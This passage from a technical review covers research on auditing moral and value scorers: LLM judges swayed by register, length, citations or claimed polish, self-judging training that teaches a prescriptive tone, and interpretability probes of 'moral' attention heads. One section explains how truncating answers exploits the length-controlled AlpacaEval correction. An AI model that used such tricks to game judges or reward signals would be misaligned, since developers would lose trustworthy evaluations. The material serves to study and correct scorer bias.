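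Some of the false alarms may have been correct. Three experts rechecked the neutral passages in the 1,584-passage test set and reclassified 278 as moralizing, raising the share of moralizing passages to 45%. The models' published accuracy and recall figures are only possible if that share was about 31% or lower, so Becker and colleagues may have graded the models against the labels from before the recheck.

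To score a document for values, the scorer has to recognise a moral appeal and then judge whether its demand is a good one. The sermon and the defence of cruelty both use values to support a demand, and the kind act doesn't. Judging the demand means noticing that the one in the defence of cruelty is for a family to stop feeding an old man.

### Were the judges reading reasoning or register?

Even a scorer that looks for moral reasoning could reward the language people usually use to express it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 language models to six moral dilemmas, including the trolley problem. Another language model assigned each response to one of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. In the lowest stages, people reason from punishment and self-interest. At Stage 4 they appeal to rules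 and social order, and at Stages 5 and 6 to social contracts and universal principles.

The judge put 86% of the responses at Stages 5 and 6. Only about 20% of human adults reason at those stages, and about half are at Stage 4. Kasat and colleagues suspect that alignment training has taught models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning but not the reasoning, and they call this "moral ventriloquism".

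If they are right that a response can sound like Stage 6 without containing such reasoning, their judge could have mistaken the wording for the reasoning. The 86% might then measure how often models mention dignity and universal rights. Some of the other results fit this reading. The judge tended to place models at higher stages when their responses had denser wording (a correlation of 0.61) or more complex syntax (0.55). Coherence did not significantly predict the stage once the analysis included the other measures. But a more sophisticated argument may also need longer and more complex sentences, so these correlations don't show whether the judge was responding to style or reasoning.

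The validation doesn't settle the question either. Kasat and colleagues compared three judges, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3, and found average stages of 5.42, 5.47 and 5.35. Similar averages don't show that the judges agreed about individual responses. If each judge had picked stages at random in the proportions the study reports, their averages would have been nearly identical, but any two would have agreed on only 41% of responses. Even if the judges agreed perfectly, they could all be responding to the same register. The team acknowledges that the results still need checking against human labels.

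Kasat and colleagues argue that a generally lenient judge couldn't explain why each model stayed at nearly the same stage across all six dilemmas. They are right about leniency, but a judge that based its scores on register would produce the same result if the models discussed every dilemma in the same elevated style. The researchers also concede that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what alignment training rewards, which makes the argument partly circular.

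Their better evidence comes from comparing the models' choices with their justifications. Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave Stage 5 or 6 justifications for choices more typical of Stage 3 or 4, but choices and justifications were strongly associated overall. Two further tests would be more informative. The same judges could score answers written by people, since the human percentages come from earlier research that used other methods. The other test would be to rewrite a simple rule-following argument in the language of rights and dignity and see whether the judges give it a higher stage.

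### Training a model on its own ratings of moral arguments

A judge's stylistic preferences matter more when developers train on its ratings. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested this with Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model. They had the model write eight arguments from each of five ethical perspectives about each of 156 dilemmas from four classic novels. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, in both orders, and training made the kinds of argument it preferred more likely.

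The model's writing became more prescriptive between its first and second pass through the dilemmas, with its use of "must" and "should" rising by about one standard deviation. It also used "because" and "though" less, wrote shorter sentences and added more bullet points. These changes occurred under all five ethical perspectives, so the model was learning a way of talking rather than a moral theory. Of the features that changed consistently, "must" and "should" had the strongest positive association with the reward.

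The trained model also gave firmer and more stable verdicts, but its moral judgment did not improve.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places, in ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect replies to people asking for advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with the narrator, whichever side was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
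| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model itself scored the replies for indirectness and framing, but a larger Gemma model's scores showed both changes in the same direction. Two variants of the training, one with synthetic dilemmas and one that also trained the model's hidden reasoning, produced similar gains in stability but no improvement in judgment over the untrained model.

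The judge had looked trustworthy before training. On 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, it picked the same argument in both orders about two-thirds of the time. In those cases it agreed with human raters 78.5% of the time, and over 93% when the human preference was strongest. Training made the model's own verdicts more stable, but it also raised the share of these pairs that the judge left undecided from 33.5% to 47.3%. When the judge did reach a decision, it agreed with people as often as before.

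This doesn't prove that the judge took a shortcut, because its instructions listed clarity, persuasiveness and suitable tone among the qualities of a good argument, so some preference for direct language was legitimate. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also trained only one small model, ran each version once, and didn't have anyone rate the trained model's arguments. They can't tell whether the prescriptive style came from self-judging in particular or from rewarding argument quality in general.

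The experiment does show why stability is a poor test of a value scorer. An auditor who scores every document twice and gets the same numbers learns only that the scorer is repeatable, and a scorer that always rewarded a confident moral tone would be repeatable too.

### When tone is evidence of an attitude

A scorer should still consider tone, because people often convey attitudes through tone alone. A joke about a famine can reveal contempt for its victims without making a false claim. The rubric in *Safety Pretraining* also takes tone into account.

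Moral vocabulary also carries some information. Among passages on which people and models mostly agreed, Becker and colleagues found five or more moral words in 28 of 31 moralizing passages and in 9 of 36 neutral ones, which makes that many moral words about 3.6 times as common in the moralizing passages. If 21% of all passages moralize, as in the full corpus, a passage with five or more moral words has about a 49% chance of moralizing. The true figure is probably lower, since these were the clearest cases and the models that helped to select them may have relied on the same words. A scorer can reasonably take the vocabulary into account, but it would still have to read the passage to find out what the writer wants.

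Tone becomes a shortcut when it affects the score regardless of what it is directed at. An auditor can detect this with the reverse test by keeping the tone and changing the advice. The abuse account ends, "if this is you ring somebody, dont wait like i did". Changing this to "if this is you keep quiet, dont blab like i did" preserves the regret, the dialect and the bleak mood, but the writer now tells victims to stay silent. Under a rubric for good values, the score should fall sharply.

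The absence of a tone is much weaker evidence than its presence. The narrator of the kind act never praises Dan, court reporters avoid showing what they feel, and some survivors describe what happened to them without emotion. A rubric could have scorers lower a score for expressed contempt and raise it for expressed concern, but not mark a document down for being matter-of-fact.

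## What scoring models respond to inside

An auditor can test a scorer from outside by rewriting a document and comparing the scores. With an open model, researchers can also change the numbers it computes while processing a text. This can show which parts of the model a judgment depends on and what those parts respond to.

### Reading a model's state and changing it

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token, and the model predicts the next word from the last token's hidden state after the final layer. An attention head is a component of a layer that brings information from earlier tokens into the hidden states of later tokens. In "Mocking a crying child is", for example, heads can carry information about "mocking" to "is", the token from which the model predicts the next word.

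Researchers commonly read a hidden state with a probe or a sparse autoencoder. A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict something about the text, such as whether it contains spelling mistakes. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model that approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large learned set. Researchers label each feature by looking at which texts activate it.

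Both methods can find information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a scorer's hidden state has only two numbers, *c* for the conduct described and *m* for spelling mistakes, and its score is 3 + *c* + 0 × *m*. If pages about bad conduct also tend to be misspelled, a probe that reads *m* will predict the score fairly well. But replacing *m* on every page with its average across pages, a form of ablation, changes no scores. Copying *m* from a well-spelled page into the run on a misspelled one, called patching, changes no scores either. The same edits to *c* change the score. Ablation and patching work like a style-only rewrite, except that the researcher edits the model's state instead of the text.

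### Does a "moral" component respond to morality?

A prompt about stealing medicine to save a child might end in "is morally", and a model might give "justified" a higher probability than "wrong" as the next word. A component that changes their relative probability could respond to moral content, to judgments by any standard, or just to the word "morally". Most earlier studies compared moral texts only with immoral or neutral ones, so their results don't show which.

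Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) designed the experiment in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* to separate these explanations. They wrote pairs of short phrases, one better and one worse, and kept the 227 pairs whose intended category five annotators confirmed. In 80 pairs the difference was moral, as in comforting or mocking a crying child. In 107 it concerned prudence, etiquette, beauty or evidence, as in greeting or avoiding the host at a party. The other 40 involved no judgement of anyone's conduct. They gave 14 open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each pair both with and without "morally" at the end.

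They measured a model's preference as

*S* = probability of 14 positive words ("right", "justified" …) − probability of 14 negative words ("wrong", "bad" …)

and subtracted the worse version's *S* from the better version's. To measure one head's effect, they processed the worse version with that head's output copied from the better version, and recorded how much *S* changed.

The team tested the ten heads in each model that had looked most specifically moral on an earlier set of pairs. For each new pair, they divided the total size of those heads' effects by the total for all heads. If the ten heads' effects add up to 0.10 and all heads' effects add up to 0.50, the ten have a share of 20%. Without this division, most heads would have looked moral, because nearly every head in the unmodified base models had a larger effect on the earlier moral prompts than on the neutral ones.

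| Measure | With "morally" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Heads' share on moral pairs ÷ their share on pairs about other norms | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Preference lost on moral pairs when the heads are removed | 23% | 18% |
| Preference lost on pairs about other norms | 28% | 21% |

These heads mattered just as much for judgments about manners or safety as for moral ones, whereas heads specific to morality would have a ratio well above 1. They also responded to good and bad luck, such as winning or losing a village raffle. Without the word "morally", their share was the same on pairs about luck as on pairs about norms.

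The result also held for 400 one-sentence scenarios that the team had not written, such as one about smothering a crying baby. Removing the heads eliminated 37–39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, compared with 1–3% for ten random heads. The result was weaker when models chose between options labelled A and B, where the heads mattered more than every random set in only about half of the models. This is a concern for value scores because a scorer usually outputs a number rather than a word like "wrong".

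The sparse autoencoder features gave a very different result. The table shows the average activation of 91 features in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which Liga and colleagues had selected because the features separated moral prompts from neutral ones.

| Phrase | Ends in "morally" | Ends in a neutral word |
|---|---|---|
| About moral conduct | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| About neutral matters | 0.096 | 0.001 |

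When the results are averaged as in the earlier four-version experiment, the word changes the activation by 0.119 and the content changes it by only 0.030. The new pairs confirmed that the word has the larger effect in all 14 sets of features the team examined, which came from seven of the models. The features were nearly as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for a moral phrase. Features that a researcher might have labelled "moral" were therefore mostly detecting the word.

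But "morally" was part of the question, not of the conduct being judged. In document scoring it would correspond to a word in the rubric, so these features are not evidence that a scorer would reward the sermon for its vocabulary. The features also captured very little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so moral content could lie in parts of the hidden state they missed.

### Neither a keyword detector nor a separate moral sense

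Without the word "morally", the models still preferred the better versions, and the ten heads still had four to five times the share of ten random heads. This suggests the models did not rely on the word. Including it strengthened the preference on moral pairs, from a median of 0.71 to 1.00, while on pairs about other norms the preference stayed at almost 0.7.

The results also don't fit the idea of a separate moral sense. The same attention heads were used for every standard, and adding a single direction to the hidden state made all kinds of judgment more favourable in all 14 models.

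The models nevertheless distinguished the standards. When the prompt ended in "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five. In 84% of matched cases, such as failing to fasten your child's seatbelt versus your own, they gave more probability to moral words when someone else was at risk. This information had a small effect on verdicts. In seven of the eight smaller models, removing the direction that carried it weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2% to 11%, and on other pairs by less or not at all.

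Models therefore seem to reach moral verdicts mainly through general mechanisms for judging good and bad, with a small contribution from information that the matter is moral. Moral judgments could affect other judgments through these shared mechanisms, and the ablation by Cho and colleagues, which improved grammar and price ratings, suggests that they do.

These results don't rule out a broader reliance on words. "Mocking" sounds bad in almost any sentence, so a model that followed the sentiment of single words would get many of the pairs right. The defence of cruelty uses pleasant words for cruel conduct, and short phrases like these can't show which of the two a scorer would follow.

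### Probes for six moral foundations

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe for each of six moral foundations, the usual five plus liberty. The models were three members of the open OLMo family, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. Each probe learned from 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, to compute

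*w* · *h* + *b*

where *h* is the hidden state and a positive result means "moral". The weights *w* point in a direction, and the cosine between two probes' directions shows how similar they are. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions.

The six moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six probes for other concepts, including sentiment, register and grammar. This suggests that the foundations are distinct but have something in common. Liga and colleagues similarly found shared machinery alongside information about each standard. The common part may be emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be more emotional than their neutral partners. Reblitz-Richardson identifies the missing control as a set of probes for emotional but non-moral content.

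The probes were 94% to 100% accurate after the first of 16 layers in the smallest model. One layer does little to combine the words, and these probes used an average over all the tokens. A method little more sophisticated than counting words could probably have done as well, so the accuracy is weak evidence that the model represented the sentences' meaning.

Reblitz-Richardson applied probes trained on plain statements to short stories about dilemmas. The probes still scored the moral text higher than its neutral partner in over 95% of pairs, but the original thresholds often failed and were close to useless for authority and loyalty.

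A probe can rank moral stories above neutral ones but still score them below its threshold for moral content. Suppose moral statements average 2 and neutral ones 0, so the threshold is 1. If stories generally score 1.2 lower, moral stories average 0.8 and neutral ones −1.2, which puts the average moral story below the threshold. A developer who uses one threshold for reports, forum posts and stories could have the same problem, even if the scorer ranks documents correctly within each register. Comparing the scores of human-checked documents from each register would reveal this problem.

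### The vocabulary-trap hypothesis

Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, 2026) looked for signs that a dilemma's incidental wording affects a model's verdict. They gave one model 54 moral prompts and used a tool, Transluce, to list the most active neurons (individual units in the model's layers), along with machine-written descriptions of what each one responds to.

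Prompts about runaway trolleys activated a large group of neurons described as responding to trains. The phrase "five people tied up" appeared alongside another group described as responding to medical restraint and bondage. Dasdan and colleagues propose that such associations could form a "vocabulary trap", in which incidental words change a verdict or the reasons for it while the morally relevant content stays the same.

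They present this only as a hypothesis, and their observations are equally compatible with harmless explanations. Neurons that respond to trains should be active when a prompt mentions trains, and knowledge of trains may help the model understand the dilemma. The team lists three tests that the hypothesis would need to pass:

- Several runs on paraphrases with the same moral content, and on similar prompts with no moral content, would show whether particular words reliably activate the neurons.
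- Verdicts and reasons, coded by rules fixed in advance, would show whether those words change the model's answers.
- Changing the neurons' activity, with suitable controls, would show whether they cause the change.

An auditor could run the second test with the rewriting method described earlier, but the first and third require access to the model's internals.

One observation counts against a simple link between moral vocabulary and neurons described as ethical. In the trolley variants, which contain almost no moral terms, the highest-ranked ethical neuron had a median activity rank of 3. In a prompt full of moral terms, which asked the model to rank moral foundations, it ranked 78th. Dasdan and colleagues suggest that concrete harm to people may matter more than vocabulary. But the measurements combined the prompt with the model's answer, so moral words in the answers could explain the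 high ranks. An ethical neuron also ranked second for a question about America's role in the world, which puts no identifiable person at risk.

### Which words reward models prefer

The most direct way to find out which words a scorer favours is to have it score every word. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) builds on this method to study ten reward models, which are scorers trained on human preferences between answers. In an earlier study, several of the same researchers had reward models score each token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama favoured "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

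Christian and colleagues used two psychological word lists to check whether this pattern was general. One contains words for agency, meaning individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, meaning relationships ("love", "family"). The other is the virtue half of MFD 2.0, the moral dictionary described earlier. The team had the reward models score words from the lists as answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and compared each category's median rank.

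When ranking words for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency, authority and fairness words higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion, care, loyalty and sanctity words lower. The differences were moderate. On average, the top 10 words included 5 communion words and no agency words in the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words in the Llama-based models.

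If the two model families rank words differently because their values differ, the difference should reverse when the question asks for the worst thing instead of the best. It did for agency, communion and care words. But Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based models did on both kinds of question, and Gemma-based models ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher on both. These three differences may therefore reflect each family's tendency to rank certain words highly whatever the question.

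The preferences came at least partly from the base models. Gemma and Llama already differed in the same way on agency and communion before any preference training. To find the words that most distinguished the two families, the team gave each token the score

½(*p* + *q*) × (ln *q* − ln *p*)

where *p* is Gemma's probability for the token and *q* is Llama's. If Gemma gives a word 5% and Llama gives it 40%, the score is 0.225 × 2.08, or about 0.47. The first factor keeps out tokens that neither model would ever use, however large the ratio between their tiny probabilities. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models.

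Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 preferences or more, and even then a model built on Qwen still differed. Another group's reward models kept a large gap after more than 630,000 preferences, though their training method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities.

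A one-word answer has no substance beyond the word, so preferring "Love" to "Freedom" is not a surface shortcut in this experiment. But a distilled document classifier also starts from a pretrained model, so two classifiers trained on the same value scores could inherit different preferences from their pretrained models. An auditor therefore can't assume that a test of one applies to the other.

### Inside models that are grading answers

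In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open models as judges on answer pairs in which the worse answer looks better. The models' verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A probe trained on their hidden states reached 84.6%.

Much of the probe's success may have come from length, because always choosing the shorter answer would be right 79.9% of the time on this set. After the team removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%. The hidden states therefore contained information, missing from the verdicts, about which answer was better.

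They also found a direction in the hidden state that encoded length. Removing it lowered their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, so length had influenced the verdicts. But agreement with human labels didn't improve, so removing a bias doesn't necessarily make a judge use the better information it has.

Mukherjee and Sitaram found no such hidden advantage on two tasks in which models scored single answers against a rubric. That setup is closer to document scoring, but each task had only 80 human-graded answers, and neither concerned values.

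Xu and colleagues, whose judges also scored single answers, found that a claim of polish can matter more than a change in wording. A note saying that an answer had been carefully revised raised the score Llama 3.1 8B gave it by an average of 0.78 points out of 10, although the answer was unchanged. Adding a few scholarly terms raised the score by 0.17. For three kinds of unfavourable cue, the team also found directions in the hidden state that affected scores. Adding these directions lowered the scores of unedited answers, and subtracting them restored the scores of edited ones. Random directions of the same size had at most a tenth of the effect. The team derived the directions from answers whose scores had moved by at least two points, so the directions describe strong reactions better than typical ones.

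None of these studies examined a model while it applied a value rubric to a web document. The classifier from *Safety Pretraining* is public and small, so it would be a practical place to start. An auditor could run the spelling test proposed earlier on harmless forum posts and average the differences between the hidden states of the original and corrected versions to get a direction for spelling. Removing that direction while the classifier scores other documents would show whether it uses spelling to detect harm, and whether it can still recognise hateful posts when the direction is removed.

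## Which corrections have been tested, and what they cost

Editing a classifier's hidden states is still an experimental way to remove a shortcut. Developers more often change the rubric, the scorer or the finished scores. Researchers have tested several such changes on chatbot answers, but apparently none on value scores of whole web documents. A correction that makes a scorer respond less to tone or length may also make it respond less to substance.

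### Telling the scorer to ignore tone

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, wanted to find web pages that might teach a model to behave badly. In their prompt, they warned the scoring model that the content may be dark or provocative and told it to "evaluate objectively regardless of tone or theme". The scoring model gives each page one score for quality and another, from 0 to 10, for how much it conveys, normalises or advocates harmful behaviour without condemning it.

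Vetter and colleagues used this instruction but reported no comparison without it, so its effect is unknown. The worked examples in the same prompt may even work against it:

- A formal list of warning signs of emotional abuse gets 0.
- A survivor's account of escaping an abusive relationship, which repeats the abuser's insults, gets 2.
- A description of a man who makes a woman doubt her own memory gets 6, a level meant for text that clearly normalises or advocates harm.

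None of these texts expresses approval of abuse. A scorer that followed the examples would probably give the abuse account a worse score than a polished advice page with the same message.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested instructions to ignore presentation. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash judged pairs of answers in which one displayed citations and source labels, and they could choose either answer or call a tie. When the two answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 still chose the cited one in 85.8% of pairs from one set of questions.

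The team then tried five prompts, from a plain request for a preference to a strict demand for ties. In one set of pairs, the cited answer was slightly less specific, and GPT-5.5 chose it 50.5% of the time with the plain prompt. Stronger instructions reduced this to zero. (Human annotators mostly called these pairs ties, so the 50.5% shows an attraction to citations more than it shows serious errors.)

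In 100 pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion, but the cited answer left out or weakened a necessary step. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of them. As the instructions became stricter, the judges began to call such pairs ties, in some cases well before the strictest prompt. They still chose a correct answer over a wrong one at least 93% of the time, so a developer who checked only clear cases would have missed this side effect.

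A document scorer can't return a tie, but its scores could bunch together in the same way. In the earlier four-version experiment, moral language moved the score by 0.85 points and conduct moved it by 1.55. Suppose an instruction to disregard moral language cut these effects to 0.20 and 0.30. Moral language would then move the score much less, but its effect would have grown from 55% to 67% of the effect of conduct.

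Zhao and colleagues mostly avoided this loss by splitting the task into two calls. In the first, a model turned each answer into a record that omitted the citations but kept the conclusion, the reasoning and any unsupported claims. In the second, the judge compared the records. Judges using this method chose the more complete answer 96.5% to 100% of the time.

For a web page, the first call could list who did what, what the writer claims and recommends, and how the writer feels about the people involved. That doubles the number of calls, and the list could omit sarcasm that shows what the writer means. People would have to compare a sample of the lists with the original pages.

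### Asking about stance and evidence

A rubric can also ask narrower questions. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had ten models respond to dilemmas that set one basic value against another, such as security against independence. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 6 on how closely it resembled the behaviour of someone who holds a given value, and from −2 to +2 on whether it defended or criticised that value.

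This split could help with the defence of cruelty, which reads like the work of a compassionate person. But it also praises compassion openly, so a careless scorer might give it +2 for stance as well. The rubric would have to define stance by what the writer recommends, which here is letting an old man go hungry.

Zhang and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, against three students. Correlations among the students, GPT-4o and a second model were all between 0.74 and 0.80, so GPT-4o agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with each other. They didn't test whether the stance score depends less on wording than the resemblance score does.

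The one adjustment for style was to subtract each model's average score from all its scores. This removes the effect of style only if style shifts all of a model's scores equally, and it also removes real differences between models' averages. If a developer did the same for websites, a hate forum and a domestic violence charity would end up with the same average score.

In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) use Gemma 3 27B to score people's chat conversations for ten values, from 1 (the person rejects the value) to 5 (the person strongly demonstrates it). The model also rates the strength of the evidence for each score from 0 to 100, and it can answer "no data".

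That last option matters for texts like the kind act, which never mentions a value. In pilot tests without it, models gave low ratings to values that hadn't come up. Even with the option, Gemma at first gave a 1 in 38% of its ratings, compared with 3.4% for GPT-5.2. In about 70% of the cases where Gemma gave a 1, GPT-5.2 found no data. The final prompt therefore explains at length that absence of evidence is different from rejection.

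Koo and colleagues then average the ratings across conversations, using the weight

*w* = [(1 − α) + α × insight ÷ 100] × evidence ÷ 100

"Insight" is the model's estimate, from 0 to 100, of how much the whole conversation reveals about the person's values. When α is 0.8, the most revealing conversations count five times as much as the least revealing.

The same formula could combine the chunks of a long document. Suppose one of ten chunks recommends cruelty and gets a rating of 1, with insight and evidence both at 90. The other nine get a neutral 3, with insight at 5 and evidence at 10. The plain average is 2.8, close to the neutral 3 despite the cruel chunk, while the weighted average is about 1.4.

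Koo and colleagues tested the full system with 18 people. Before seeing any results, participants said how they thought their values differed between relationships. The system agreed with them about the direction of the difference 71.2% of the time, excluding neutral answers. The team chose α from pilot users' impressions and didn't test whether the evidence question reduces the influence of style. The question could even increase that influence, because the prompt gives "explicit statements" as an example of strong evidence, and the sermon is made up almost entirely of them. A document rubric would work better if it counted specific conduct, reasons and advice as evidence.

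### Reasoning before the verdict

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared small Qwen 3 models with and without written reasoning before the verdict. They tested how consistent the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts stayed under six possible biases, such as a note that most people prefer one answer. With reasoning, average consistency rose from 85.3% to 91.1%. Verbosity was the hardest case, rising from 73.9% to 83.5%, while the average for the other five biases rose from 87.6% to 92.6%.

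Reasoning took about 1.8 times as much computation. On safety questions, a detailed rubric improved accuracy more than reasoning did and added only about a quarter to the computation. The same model's accuracy was 84.2% with a plain prompt, 87.7% with reasoning and 95.3% with a rubric. Value scoring also applies a written policy, so a developer might try improving the rubric before adding reasoning. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did worse than guessing on these questions, and the rubric lowered its accuracy further.

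The best way to reduce bias can also depend on which model is the judge. Soumik tried several methods on five models, and the best method varied from model to model.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two other methods. One warns the judge about a specific bias before it decides. In the other, the judge decides, checks whether the bias influenced its verdict, and decides again. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer, out of 500 pairs for each bias.

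| Judge | Bias | Plain prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Verbosity | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Positive sentiment | 86.4% | 90.8% | 89.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Formatting | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Verbosity | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Positive sentiment | 86.2% | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Formatting | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
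| Gemma 4 26B | Verbosity | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Positive sentiment | 78.9% | 81.2% | 82.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Formatting | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |

The warning did little against verbosity or formatting. It lowered accuracy in five of those six rows, though never by more than five pairs out of 500. It worked much better against invented citations, raising Gemma's accuracy from 51.0% to 74.8%, compared with 65.6% for self-critique.

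Self-critique helped in every row of the table. Claude's accuracy on verbosity rose to 98.6% when it was told what to look for, but only to 94.8% when it was asked to consider "any systematic bias". The method also adds model calls for every item. Yin and colleagues built their own tests from questions with factual answers, and note that the results may not carry over to subjective judgments.

These experiments can reward over-correction. Jayarao and colleagues lengthened only the worse answer, and the correct answer in Yin and colleagues' formatting test was always the plain one. A judge that had started penalizing long or well-formatted answers would have looked less biased. A fair test of any correction should also add the feature to the better answer, as Lukassen and colleagues did with padding.

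In a large corpus, it is practical to use reasoning or self-critique only on the sample that a large model labels. The distilled classifier that scores the remaining documents does neither. Even when trained on better labels, it might still rely on surface features, such as whether a document looks like a forum post.

### Training on pairs that differ only in style

Retraining can change the classifier itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues took ordinary training pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and had GPT-4o add a feature such as jargon to the rejected one. Further training on these pairs taught reward models to rank the altered answer below the preferred one.

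The table shows how often the reward models disagreed with the human majority about pairs that differed in one feature.

| Feature | Change in disagreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 (from 40.6% to 44.4%) |
| List layout | +4.7 (from 12.6% to 17.3%) |
| Average of the five | −6.9 (from 39.4% to 32.5%) |

The average gap between how often models and people preferred the altered answer also fell, from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed, so the training did little damage elsewhere.

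Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to over-correction. Before the extra training, the models favoured lists about as much as people did and favoured flattery less than people did, so neither preference needed reducing. Each increase is only four or five pairs in 100, but the explanation is plausible because the new training pairs always put the feature in the worse answer, which trained the models to penalise it instead of ignoring it.

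A classifier that outputs a score can learn to ignore a feature more directly. If *y* is the score it should give document *d*, and *d′* is a style-only rewrite, a developer could train it to minimise

(*S*(*d*) − *y*)² + λ(*S*(*d′*) − *S*(*d*))²

The second term penalises any difference between the two versions' scores, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. If λ is too large, the classifier can achieve a low loss by giving every document nearly the same score. Adding pairs with the same style but different conduct would discourage this. The target *y* usually comes from a larger model, which may have the same bias. Averaging that model's scores for both versions would remove some of that bias.

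Fixed rules can produce the pairs without a language model. *DynaCF* (2026), a later method for training reward models, alters texts this way and keeps only the versions that stay close to the original. In mathematics and code, the altered versions must keep the numbers and other key structure. Rules would suit spelling well, since a program can add or correct common mistakes without changing anything else.

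### Subtracting the effect of length

A developer who can't retrain the scorer can adjust its scores. The best-known example is a correction to AlpacaEval, a 2023 test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. Asking a chatbot for more detail could greatly improve its result. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the result would be if both models' answers had the same length.

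They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

probability that the chatbot wins = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(Δ ÷ σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ]

where logistic(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*). The three parts are:

- θ_m − θ_b, the overall difference between the chatbot *m* and the baseline *b*;
- φ × tanh(Δ ÷ σ), the effect of length, where Δ is the difference in length and σ is the standard deviation of such differences (the tanh function levels off, so each extra paragraph counts for less);
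- (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ, an adjustment for the difficulty of the instruction.

The corrected win rate is the average predicted chance of winning across the instructions, with the length term set to zero. Suppose a chatbot's overall difference is −0.3, φ is 1, the difficulty term is zero, and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, so the predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.46), or 61%. Without the length term, it is logistic(−0.3), or 43%.

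The correction made the test much harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues asked one GPT-4 model for concise or detailed answers, its uncorrected win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its corrected rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The test's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). Length still had some influence after the correction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one model's corrected win rate from 23% to 29% by changing the length it was told to aim for.

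Dubois and colleagues also found a way to exploit the correction. They cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and similar in length. The win rate was an appropriately low 3.7% before the correction but 25.9% after it, because the regression attributed the losses to short length and then removed the effect of length. A penalty on large values of φ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the original.

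### When a correction removes substance

The truncated answers were both short and bad, and the regression couldn't separate the effect of length from that of quality. Documents have the opposite problem if longer ones contain more real moral reasoning, because they would then be both long and good.

*MoReBench* (2025), a test of how models reason about moral dilemmas, uses a simpler correction. A judge checks each model's reasoning against criteria written by experts, such as whether it identifies everyone affected. Longer reasoning has more chances to meet the criteria, so the benchmark also reports

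corrected score = score × 1,000 ÷ average length in characters

Suppose one model scores 40 with 1,000 characters, and another scores 60 with 2,000 because it covers more of what matters. The corrected scores, per 1,000 characters, are 40 and 30, so the more thorough model comes second. It would need an uncorrected score above 80 to stay first.

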